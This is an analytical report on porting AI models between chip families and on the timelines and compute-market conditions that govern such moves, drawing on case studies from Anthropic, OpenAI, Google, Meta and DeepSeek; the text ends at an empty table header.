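An older example shows how closely training code can depend on the wiring between chips. In *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained models on 4,096 chips laid out in a 128-by-32 grid. Some of the links along the longer side ran between separate machines and were slower. They summed results along the shorter side first, so each chip had only a thirty-second of the data to send along the longer side. This worked very well on that cluster but would have had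 no particular advantage on one with a different layout.

### Why the lab must test a ported model again

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the answer. With three digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Two kinds of chip split up the same sum differently, so a ported model's results will differ slightly from the original's.

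Most of these differences are harmless. But a model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it picks and alter the rest of the answer. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can also send a token to a different expert. Google's engineers checked for this by comparing their fast routing kernels with a slower, more precise calculation, and found no deviation.

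The chips also support different number formats. Nvidia's newer GPUs can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, while Ironwood can do so with 8-bit numbers but not 4-bit ones. A lab that served a model in 4 bits on Nvidia would probably switch to 8 bits on Ironwood, which doubles the memory the weights need and might slightly improve the answers. Moving from 8 bits on Ironwood to 4 bits on Nvidia could make the answers worse.

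Bugs in the new kernels are a bigger worry than rounding, because rounding errors tend to cancel out while a faulty kernel can damage every answer of a certain type. The lab therefore needs to rerun its capability tests on the ported model, and it should rerun its safety tests too, since its evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests came from the old version. These tests may still miss a fault that affects one request in ten thousand until the model is serving real users.

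A sudden cutoff makes this checking harder. The best test is to give both versions the same prompts and compare the results. Once the lab loses access to the old chips, it can do this only if it saved detailed outputs beforehand or still has similar chips at another host.

### Why training is harder to move than serving

Serving needs only the forward calculation, from prompt to answer. Training also runs the calculation backward to find how each weight should change, then updates the weights. These two steps need their own kernels and data exchanges, and they must work across a whole cluster. A lab can check a port for serving on a few dozen chips and then copy that setup, but it can't be confident in a port for training until it has run training at close to full size.

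Training also has no exact answer to check against, because two correct runs end with different weights. Engineers can compare a new run's early progress with an old run's, but a small fault may show only after weeks. A fault in serving spoils some answers until someone fixes it, but a fault in training damages the weights, and the lab may have to return to an old checkpoint and repeat the work.

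Ordinary training scripts can also cause trouble. On GPUs, one process in a large job commonly does a little extra work, such as keeping the logs. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that PyTorch/XLA, Google's earlier software for running PyTorch on TPUs, required every process to run identical code, so developers had to find and remove these differences. The software that replaced it allows such differences.

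A half-finished run is the hardest to move. Its checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state, a record of recent changes that guides the next update. The old software has usually saved both in pieces that match the old cluster, and engineers must reassemble them for the new one. The model's shape is also fixed by then, whereas for a new run the lab can choose head widths of 128 or 256 to suit a TPU, as Basile and colleagues recommend. A lab might therefore look for the same kind of chip to finish its current run and use the new kind for the next one.

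Serving a model quickly is also hard. In September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues found that the public TPU software still lacked tuned versions of two common ways to speed up serving. One uses a small model to draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. The other reads prompts on one group of chips and writes answers on another. Using the second method, Nvidia's GB300 racks delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood TPUs at moderate response times. A lab could accept a similar penalty for a few months by paying more or limiting its users.

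### What has improved since 2023

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of how poorly AI software moves between kinds of chip. The team tested about 65 functions from each of three frameworks, PyTorch, JAX and Google's older TensorFlow. They chose the 20 most-used functions in each framework and five random ones from each tenth of its popularity ranking. They adapted each framework's own tests, ran them on one Nvidia T4 GPU and one third-generation TPU system, and averaged the times of three runs.

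On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed in part or completely, compared with 8% on the GPU. The 20 most popular functions failed about as often as the rest. Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81.4% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. Only 3% of JAX functions failed on the TPU, and 91.8% ran faster there than on the GPU.

The problem in 2023 was mostly PyTorch's software for TPUs, since JAX did well on the same chip. The measured slowdowns also overstate what a lab would have seen, because the study timed functions one at a time, while TPUs get much of their speed from compiling many operations into one program. Some of the measured time was probably compilation. For example, sorting a small list in PyTorch took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, which is hard to explain by the arithmetic alone.

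Google has since replaced that software with TorchTPU, which it built with Meta's PyTorch team and whose code it released in October 2026. TorchTPU lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device, and a developer can often move a model by changing "cuda" to "tpu" in one line. *Introducing TorchTPU* (TorchTPU Team, 2026) reports that the software supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations and runs the 5,000 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It also warns that the one-line change alone will not reach the TPU's best speed, because a model's tensor shapes may suit a GPU instead.

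Amazon released a similar package the same week, TorchNeuron, for Trainium2 and Trainium3. It is still a public test version. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of one-word change. Amazon and the speech-recognition company Deepgram reported speed gains on Trainium2, but only after months of tuning, according to *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026).

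These tools have largely solved the problem that Mince and colleagues measured, at least for popular models on TPUs, but engineers still have to do the tuning. Ibarra and colleagues point out that TorchTPU still relies on XLA and on kernels written specially for TPUs, though engineers can reuse many existing ones. The results can be very good once that work is done. On Qwen3.5-397B, with both chips using 8-bit numbers and the same simple serving method, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200.

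### One port in detail: Gemma 4 on TPUs

*Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (Kishnani, Goel and colleagues, June 2026) describes a complete port. Gemma 4 31B is an open Google model with 31 billion weights. The team used 10,000 examples to train it to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. They compared two Nvidia H100 GPUs with TPU systems of similar hourly price, using four fifth-generation chips for training and eight sixth-generation chips for serving.

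The port predates TorchTPU's public release, so the team moved the training code from PyTorch to JAX. They had to change several things:

- They set out explicitly how the model would divide among the chips. Some of Gemma's layers have four heads of a certain type, so the team could split each layer at most four ways.
- The JAX version of Gemma used different names for parts of the model and stored two of them as one block, so the team adjusted the code that attaches the extra weights.
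- They corrected the instructions for spreading those extra weights across chips, because the software had copied instructions meant for larger matrices.
- They rebuilt the code that feeds in the training examples.
- They wrote a program to convert the finished checkpoint, since no existing tool could merge it with the original model.

This took roughly a week. The serving side needed a special software package and about eight minutes of compiling at each fresh start.

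| Measure | TPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3.34 hours | 5.39 hours |
| Training cost | $56 | $119 |
| Top serving speed, 512-token prompts | 1,403 tokens per second | 1,490 tokens per second |
| Top serving speed, 4,096-token prompts | 1,206 tokens per second | 728 tokens per second |
| Serving cost per million tokens, short prompts | $4.27 | $4.13 |
| Serving cost per million tokens, 4,096-token prompts | $4.95 | $8.44 |
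| Attempts that solved a Verilog problem | 64.1% | 69.7% |

The TPUs were cheaper to train on and much better with long prompts. But the comparison used setups of similar price rather than equal numbers of chips, and each H100 trained about 27% faster than each TPU. The team also skipped compilation in the GPU run to avoid conflicts with Gemma's unusual attention layers, so a better-tuned GPU setup might have narrowed the gap.

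The lower test score is the more useful result for a lab planning a move. The paper attributes it to chance in one place and to a difference in training in another. Both runs used the same main settings, but the GPU version learned from both the prompts and the answers, while the TPU version learned only from the answers. The GPU software also limited sudden large changes to the weights by default, and the TPU version did not. The team also ran the two test sets through different software. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap, and the experiment cannot separate them from the effect of the chip. A frontier lab would have the same problem with a much more expensive model.

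### Why frontier models may be harder

The Gemma port used at most eight chips, so it did not test the long-distance networking that makes large training runs difficult. It trained for a few hours, whereas a frontier run lasts weeks or months and the software has to recover when chips fail. Gemma was also easy to move to a TPU because Google makes both and someone had already written a JAX version. A lab's private model would have no ready-made version unless the lab had written one.

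Evidence at larger scale is limited. Google has checked TorchTPU training on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). The best result in that report, 52% of the chips' theoretical speed, came from a test with an 8-billion-weight model. Keeping thousands of chips busy is harder with a model hundreds of times larger, because more of the time goes to exchanging data. The work on Qwen3.5-397B is better evidence for serving, because the model is large and modern in design, but Google's own specialists did the tuning.

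Frontier labs have some advantages over the Gemma team. They employ kernel specialists, and some have already done much of the work. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic runs its own serving software on Trainium, with all-custom kernels. Anthropic also uses TPUs and GPUs heavily, so it must already have fast code for its models' main operations on all three. After a cutoff, it would mostly need to adapt its newest models and shift work between systems it knows.

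It is less clear how ready Anthropic is for each kind of work. Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic's Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) describes Trainium as Anthropic's main training chip and says it uses TPUs for both serving and training, whereas Ibarra and colleagues say it uses TPUs mainly for training. If Anthropic trains its largest models on both chips, losing one would be much less serious. OpenAI did not say it planned to buy TPUs until October 2026, so it has probably done less to prepare for a move to them.

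## How long has switching chips taken, and can AI shorten it?

The known moves range from four weeks, for OpenAI's first small model on Cerebras chips, to more than two years, for Anthropic's shift of most of its serving to Trainium. Neither figure measures porting time precisely. Companies tend to announce a partnership after their engineers have begun work, which makes a move look faster than it was. They also wait for chips that are not ready, which makes it look slower. The histories still show which parts of a move were slow or went wrong, and AI would have to speed up those parts to shorten a move much.

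### Anthropic's move to Trainium

In September 2023, Anthropic agreed to build and train its future models on Amazon's chips as part of a deal in which Amazon would invest up to $4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023). The later dates come from Anthropic's announcement of a wider partnership, its *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025), and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-generated transcript of a talk at Amazon's cloud conference.

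| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic commits to Amazon's chips |
| November 2024 | Anthropic's engineers are writing low-level Trainium kernels, and Amazon becomes its main training partner |
| December 2024 | A fast version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, runs on Trainium2 in a public preview |
| October 2025 | Amazon launches Project Rainier with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips |
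| December 2025 | Most Claude traffic runs on Trainium2, across nearly a million chips |

Anthropic took 14 months to get from the commitment to its first public service on Trainium2, and about 26 months to move most of the traffic. It spent much of that time waiting for Amazon's servers and data centers. Amazon launched its Trainium2 servers in the same week as the Haiku preview, so Anthropic could not have served customers on them much earlier. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, September 2025) reported that Amazon had more than 1.3 GW of data centers for Anthropic in the last stages of construction, and that trouble assembling the Trainium systems had delayed their use.

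The same analysts believed that Google was then serving most of Claude's traffic. Three months later Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's work on serving with Trainium, told the Amazon conference that most of that traffic ran on Trainium2. If both were right, the majority moved from Google to Trainium2 in about three months, just as Project Rainier opened. Anthropic's software must have been largely ready by then, and the pace must have depended on when the chips arrived. A lab that has already ported its software could probably move serving about as fast as a new host can switch machines on.

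Getting the software to that point required engineers who were hard to find. In November 2023 Anthropic had new TPU and GPU clusters and was expecting a large Trainium one, but it had too few engineers who could tune code for them, according to *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* by Tristan Hume, a lead on the team responsible for that work. Hume appealed for applicants on Twitter and spent two weeks designing a test for them. The first hires through the normal process arrived in late January. One who started in early February soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch because index numbers had grown too large for 32 bits. So a lab with plenty of money and chips still needed more than two months to add its first specialists, and an emergency port would depend mainly on the people already there.

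Tuning also continues long after a model first runs. Gray described at the conference how his team had tuned one attention kernel. Switching one large multiplication from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubled its speed. The team then noticed that the chip's multiplication unit kept stopping while results moved between memory banks in many small steps. Using fewer, larger steps made the attention stage 13% faster. The tuned kernel kept the multiplication unit about 60% busy on Trainium2 and more than 90% busy on Trainium3, which Amazon had made generally available that week.

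That last result is encouraging for moves within one family of chips, but Anthropic had unusual help. Amazon says its chip designers talk with Anthropic's engineers almost every day. A lab that left Amazon after a dispute would lose that help with its remaining Trainium work and would need similar help from its new host.

### The faults of August 2025

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and it required each version to give equally good answers. In August and early September, users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic published an account that September in which it traced the complaints to three separate faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes.

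| Fault | Models affected | Duration or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a different prompt length | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for the Opus models, and to September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| A hidden bug in the TPU compiler damaged the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

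Two of the three faults were specific to TPUs, chips Anthropic had used for years. The compiler bug is the more worrying one for a lab planning a port, because it was in software Anthropic had not written and it did not stop the model from working.

Anthropic's tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the conversations in which the problems appeared, according to passages quoted in Willison (2025). The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

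A lab in the middle of a forced move would find such faults harder to fix. Anthropic ended 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 by going back to the previous version of its serving software, according to its notice at the time (reproduced in Willison, 2025). A lab that had just moved to a new chip would have no earlier version to go back to. It would also be changing much more than one setting, so it should expect several faults of this kind in its first month, some lasting a week or two.

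Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered after the episode whether running on three kinds of chip was worth the loss in speed and quality. That's a fair question for ordinary business, but using all three also gives Anthropic some protection, because it can find these faults one at a time while the rest of its fleet keeps working.

### OpenAI beyond Nvidia

OpenAI's quickest documented move was to Cerebras, whose chip is the size of a dinner plate and generates text very fast. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras hardware four weeks after the companies announced their partnership on January 14, 2026 (Willison, 2026). It connected the chips to its existing serving system, so its coding product could use them alongside GPUs.

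The port itself probably took longer than four weeks, since engineers usually start work before the public announcement. OpenAI also made the port easier by choosing a smaller, text-only version of GPT-5.3-Codex. In a cutoff, a lab would have to move the models its customers already depend on, even if others were easier to port.

When Microsoft unveiled its Maia 200 chip in January 2026, the chip was already running GPT-5.2 for customers, according to GeekWire, only a month after OpenAI released the model. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* is therefore not quite right to call Codex-Spark OpenAI's first GPT model to run on non-Nvidia hardware. Microsoft, which has a license to OpenAI's models, presumably did much of the work of moving GPT-5.2 to Maia, and it probably had the model before the public did. The example suggests that a host can port a lab's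 model quickly when it has the weights, its own chip designers and a reason to hurry.

OpenAI's deals with Amazon allow a comparison between moving to a new host and moving to a new chip. The first large deal, in November 2025, was for Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI said it would start using the capacity immediately, with all of it due by the end of 2026. The hardware was familiar, so the schedule depended on delivery. The February 2026 deal also committed OpenAI to 2 gigawatts of Trainium, and adapting its software to that chip is a much larger engineering job. Amazon says it was offering OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to its cloud customers by July 9. But Amazon owns large numbers of both Nvidia GPUs and Trainium chips, so the launch does not prove that OpenAI had finished a port to Trainium in four and a half months.

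There is less evidence so far from OpenAI's other suppliers. OpenAI signed a multi-year deal with AMD in October 2025 and has been adding AMD capacity since, while its plans for TPUs are only weeks old. Little is public about how well its models run on either chip. OpenAI described GPUs as the foundation of its computing when it launched the Cerebras model, and it has almost certainly done its largest training runs on Nvidia's.

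Anthropic has more time to prepare for a similar move to AMD, with roughly six to eleven months between signing the deal and receiving the first machines. AMD will use Claude to speed up work on ROCm, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). The move should be a good test of how much AI can shorten a port, although it will be hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of AMD's engineers.

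### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

The closest public case to a forced switch is DeepSeek's. After the Chinese lab became famous for its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend but never completed a successful run, according to the Financial Times, which cited three people familiar with the matter. Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but they didn't solve the problem, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for serving. R2 missed its planned May launch mainly because of the training problems, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025).

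SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that analysts considered Huawei's Ascend chips unstable, with slower links between chips and worse software than Nvidia's. It also reported praise for Huawei's large servers, which on paper surpassed Nvidia's in total computing power. Serving can tolerate instability and slow links better than training can. A server that crashes loses a few answers and restarts, but a training run stops whenever one of its thousands of chips fails, and it runs only as fast as its slowest links.

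DeepSeek's next release, a week after the Financial Times report, was V3.1 rather than R2. DeepSeek had optimized it for Chinese chips, according to Goldman (2025), in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*. So the lab kept pursuing the switch and began adapting its models to the hardware. This takes at least one new generation of model but avoids some of the difficulties of moving an old one.

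This is one anonymous account of one lab, and Ascend was much less proven for large training runs than TPUs are. A lab moving from Nvidia to TPUs today would be using hardware on which Google has trained frontier models for years. But DeepSeek lost months even though it had the chip's maker on site and could return to its old chips when the attempt failed, advantages that a lab might lack in a cutoff.

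### What AI agents can already write

Most of these moves began before AI could write good low-level code, so AI might now remove most of the delay. The most detailed evidence is *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta about a system that writes kernels for the models that choose which ads to show. Meta runs these models on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips. The Meta team estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to tune one kernel for one kind of chip.

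The system starts from a plain PyTorch version of an operation and asks a language model for a faster kernel. It runs the result on the real chip, checks the answers against the PyTorch version and measures the speed. It includes these measurements in the request for the next attempt. It keeps a tree of attempts so it can return to a promising one when a later change fails. It can also look up manuals and examples for each chip. This matters for MTIA because Meta's design documents are not public, so language models were not trained on them.

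Meta tested the system on 160 basic PyTorch operations for each of the three kinds of chip, and all 480 kernels gave correct answers. The system also solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. Writing kernels now takes hours instead of weeks. According to Meta, earlier systems from AMD, Amazon and the startup Cognition mostly worked on a single company's chips and used inputs of fixed size.

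One search for a convolution kernel, which scans a user's history for patterns, took 300 attempts. Each attempt takes about 8 to 12 minutes, so running them one after another would take 40 to 60 hours. Meta shortens the search by testing attempts in parallel on a pool of hundreds of chips.

It is less clear whether the kernels match the best human-written ones. Meta describes them as competitive with expert versions, but most of its figures, including a headline speedup of up to 17 times, compare them with ordinary PyTorch code, which a frontier lab would not use for its main operations.

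Meta also tested the convolution kernel against a tougher baseline, a common trick that uses Nvidia's own hand-tuned library. On the input size Meta cared about, the new kernel was 1.62 times as fast on Nvidia's H100. It beat the trick by only 6% on AMD's MI350, but was 4.71 times as fast on MTIA, where the existing libraries were limited. On a much larger input that the search had not targeted, the kernel took about twice as long as Nvidia's library. Meta handles this by using each new kernel only where it is faster.

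Such a system would therefore help a lab most, at least at first, when it moves to a young chip with poor libraries. On a mature chip, the vendor's specialists have already tuned the operations that take up most of a language model's time.

Anthropic's hiring test compares AI with strong human engineers more directly. Applicants speed up a program on a simulated chip that resembles a TPU, and more than 1,000 people have taken the test. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the time limit, and later that year Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human result in two hours. Hume also reports that Opus 4.5 stopped early because it concluded that memory speed made further progress impossible. It found a way around the memory limit only after Hume told it what score was achievable.

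The fastest human solution, written with unlimited time, was still well ahead of Anthropic's results at the time. Opus 4.5 brought the program down to 1,487 clock cycles after 11.5 hours, and to 1,363 with an improved setup. These models are now about a year old and their successors are much better, so a lab should assume that AI can write most kernels at or near expert speed. However, the simulated chip had only one core by then, and the test did not involve a network of chips.

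### Why a training run is harder to hurry

A training run can be unstable across thousands of chips even if its kernels are correct. DeepSeek seems to have had trouble with that stability, and neither Meta's system nor Anthropic's test showed whether AI can achieve it. Hume writes that Anthropic's performance engineers now spend their time on difficult debugging, system design and checking that the systems are correct. AI has taken over much of the code-writing, but whether a port can be trusted depends on the work those engineers still do.

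Testing limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a lab needs 60 new kernels and each takes an expert five weeks. Twenty specialists would finish in 15 weeks, and eight weeks of testing on larger and larger groups of chips would bring the port to 23 weeks. AI agents working in parallel might write all the kernels in a week, but with the same testing the port would still take nine weeks.

AI agents can also help with testing by reading logs around the clock, comparing results from two chips and suggesting causes for a fault. But some faults appear only weeks into a run, and faster analysis doesn't make them appear sooner. Engineers can sometimes trigger these faults early, for example by switching off machines, but they first have to guess what kind of fault to look for.

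### Porting times for two kinds of lab

The ranges below are judgments based on these cases, not measurements. They cover only the software work and assume the lab has a test cluster of the new chips and can use AI freely. The lab counts as finished when it would be willing to serve paying customers, or do a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, on the new chip.

| Work to move | Lab that already uses the second chip at scale | Lab that does not |
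|---|---|---|
| Serving its newest model | 1 to 4 weeks | 1 to 3 months |
| Training a new frontier model | 3 to 8 weeks | 4 to 12 months |

A lab that already uses the chip can move serving to it quickly because the main kernels exist. If the newest model already runs there, the software work takes only days. If it doesn't, about a week is a reasonable minimum with today's tools, based on the Gemma team's port of a much smaller model. The upper estimate allows two or three weeks for the kind of fault that Anthropic found in August 2025. Training takes longer to move because the lab has to repeat its tests at increasing scale, even if it has trained older models on the same chip.

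A lab new to the chip has to write all the kernels it needs and learn the hardware's quirks. Google's specialists took about three months to make one open model run several times faster on Google's own TPUs. According to Kazuya, a video-generation startup took three to four months to build its model with Trainium's kernel language. AI should greatly shorten the first stage of this work, which is why the range for serving starts at one month. A lab could also start serving before it finished tuning, if it accepted a higher cost per answer.

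The range for training is wide because the cases are so different. Anthropic took about two years to go from committing to Trainium to having a giant cluster, but much of that time was construction. DeepSeek failed after several months on a less mature chip. Four months is plausible for a strong team moving to TPUs with Google's help, since others have already found many of the faults. A year is more likely for a chip that nobody has used for a frontier run. The attempt could also fail, and the lab would then have to find more of the chips it used before.

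Anthropic belongs in the middle column for Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and in the right-hand column for AMD until its first machines have been running for a while. OpenAI probably belongs in the right-hand column for TPUs. Its column for Trainium is harder to judge, because it has had since at least February to prepare.

### If the lab loses its AI workers too

All these ranges assume that AI agents do much of the work, and the agents run on the same kind of computing that the host has just withdrawn. How much this matters depends on the size of the cutoff. Five thousand accelerators, less than half a percent of the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025, would probably support a very large team of porting agents. A lab that lost 40% of its machines could keep those agents running by giving up some experiments.

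A lab would also need some of the new chips so that its agents could test the code they write. Meta's system can write kernels on one set of machines and test them on another, so the lab could keep its agents on chips it already has and rent a small number of the new ones.

In a near-total cutoff, the lab might have to buy access to another company's AI. Meta did this by choice, since its system could use Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 as well as Meta's own models. A displaced lab could rent a rival's model too, but the rival could refuse, and using the model would expose code for the lab's most secret systems. Running an open-weight model on ordinary rented GPUs would be safer, though the model would be weaker than the lab's own.

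If the lab had to rely mostly on people, moving to a familiar chip would take about as long, because most of the kernels already exist. On an unfamiliar chip, serving work that would have taken a month could take three, and training could take well over a year. The lab can prepare for this cheaply by keeping a working copy of its best coding model and its agents' tools at a second host.

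## How much computing could other hosts free up?

Going by what SpaceX supplied to Anthropic in 2026, one willing host with Nvidia GPUs can free up about 300 megawatts in a month and perhaps 500 in two. Replacing 2 gigawatts would take several such hosts at once. Most of the large ones have promised much of their capacity to OpenAI or Anthropic, or need it for their own models. A lab that wanted TPUs or Trainium would have very few hosts to choose from.

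### How Colossus 1 changed hands

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had too few chips for its customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that its revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*). Anthropic responded by rationing use, making subscribers' allowances run out faster during the hours when Europe and America were both at work (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*).

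On May 6, Anthropic announced that it had leased all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It expected access "within the month," according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. The same day, it doubled paying users' five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, and ended the peak-hour penalty for its Pro and Max plans. SpaceX is unlikely to have handed over 220,000 GPUs that day, so either the companies had already begun the changeover or Anthropic was drawing on reserve capacity that it expected to replenish within weeks.

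The companies seem to have agreed quickly. Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year and met its leaders only the week before the announcement. Anthropic also had little software to port because it already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs.

SpaceX's June prospectus described a larger deal of about 325,000 GPUs, some at the newer Colossus 2, with a reduced fee while capacity grew in May and June. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said the company would add GB200s, a newer Nvidia model, at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Most of the computing was for serving. SpaceX appears to have delivered roughly on time. Anthropic apparently paid it an average of $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter, more than the full monthly fee of $1.25 billion in the prospectus.

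By October the monthly fee at full delivery had risen to $3.1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' description of the October terms includes a price but no number of GPUs, so the number here is a rough estimate based on Google's deal with SpaceX. Google pays $920 million a month, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026), for about 110,000 GPUs, or around $11.50 per GPU per hour. If Anthropic's added GPUs cost the same, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 of them. The power figures in the last two rows below assume that each newer GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling.

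| When, in 2026 | What SpaceX agreed to supply | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month after May 6 | Colossus 1 | Over 220,000 | Over 300 MW |
| End of June | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | About 325,000 | About 500 MW |
| December | The expanded deal | Perhaps 545,000 | Perhaps 950 MW |

Most of the growth after June must have come from new machines. SpaceX said in its prospectus that the two Colossus sites provided about 1.0 GW in total. Anthropic's December capacity and Google's 110,000 GPUs would need nearly 1.2 GW, which would leave nothing for SpaceX's own models. Analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura also reported that SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since the middle of the year, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？*. The first 500 MW is therefore a better guide than the last 450 MW to what a host can free up at short notice.

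### Why SpaceX had a site to spare

In a post quoted by Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk explained that SpaceX "had already moved training to Colossus 2." Several reports add that Colossus 1 was poorly suited to training a frontier model.

One problem with Colossus 1 was its mix of chips. Analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, estimated that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. In most large training runs, every chip must finish its part of a step before any chip can start the next. If a GB200 takes one second and an H100 takes two, the GB200 sits idle half the time. Serving a model can avoid this problem because each small group of chips answers its own requests.

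Bloomberg reported that SpaceX also ran into delays linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that the site's network equipment was aging. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, concludes from this that SpaceX had no capacity to spare and rented out the site because it could not make it work for its own models.

That conclusion is too strong. SpaceX told investors that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity," and an analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Grok had never gained enough users to need all of Colossus 1. If Grok had been as popular as Claude, SpaceX could have used the site to serve Grok. The mix of chips is not a complete explanation either, because SpaceX could have trained on the 150,000 H100s alone.

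Tom's Hardware and Axios both mention that SpaceX's GPUs ran at only 11% utilization. That figure is the arithmetic the chips did as a share of their theoretical maximum, so it does not mean 89% of them were switched off. Google and Meta typically reach 40% or more, so SpaceX got a little over a quarter as much work from its GPUs as those companies would have. Axios could not tell how much of the shortfall came from weak demand rather than inefficiency.

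Colossus 1 is therefore good evidence that a lab can quickly find a large site for serving, but weaker evidence that it can find one for training. The sites owners are most willing to give up will tend to have older chips or slower networks. If the lab still had newer clusters elsewhere, it could move its serving from those to the older site and use the freed clusters for training.

### How tight is the market?

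In a June 1 letter to the SEC quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX wrote that if Anthropic left, the capacity would "easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier computing was in such short supply. SpaceX had reason to exaggerate, but other buyers and sellers were acting as though it was right. In August, Anthropic made a $10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra, a seven-month-old startup, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*. Nebius, which mainly rents out AI chips, raised its hourly prices for four kinds of Nvidia GPU by 17% to 21% starting October 1, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

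Google's deal with SpaceX is probably the best sign of a shortage. Google is one of the largest owners of AI computing in the world, and if it had 110,000 suitable GPUs to spare, it would not be paying a competitor $920 million a month for them. Musk says Google has asked for more.

Nvidia said in November that clouds were running full. On its earnings call, it told investors that customers were renewing multi-year leases on H100- and H200-generation GPUs at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of the call. Nvidia benefits when its customers expect scarcity, but if rents had been falling, its claim about renewal prices would have been easy to disprove.

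Within a week, on November 24, SemiAnalysis told clients that rental prices were starting to cool more widely. According to Parekh, SpaceX had cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200, by 20% to 35%. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. These are probably the H200s at Colossus 1, since Mirae estimated that site had the same number. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. It could still redeploy Anthropic's capacity, but by November it had to offer a discount.

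The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus of servers. The prices below come from Parekh and two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* and *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell GPUs.

| GPU | Rent per GPU per hour | Recent change |
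|---|---|---|
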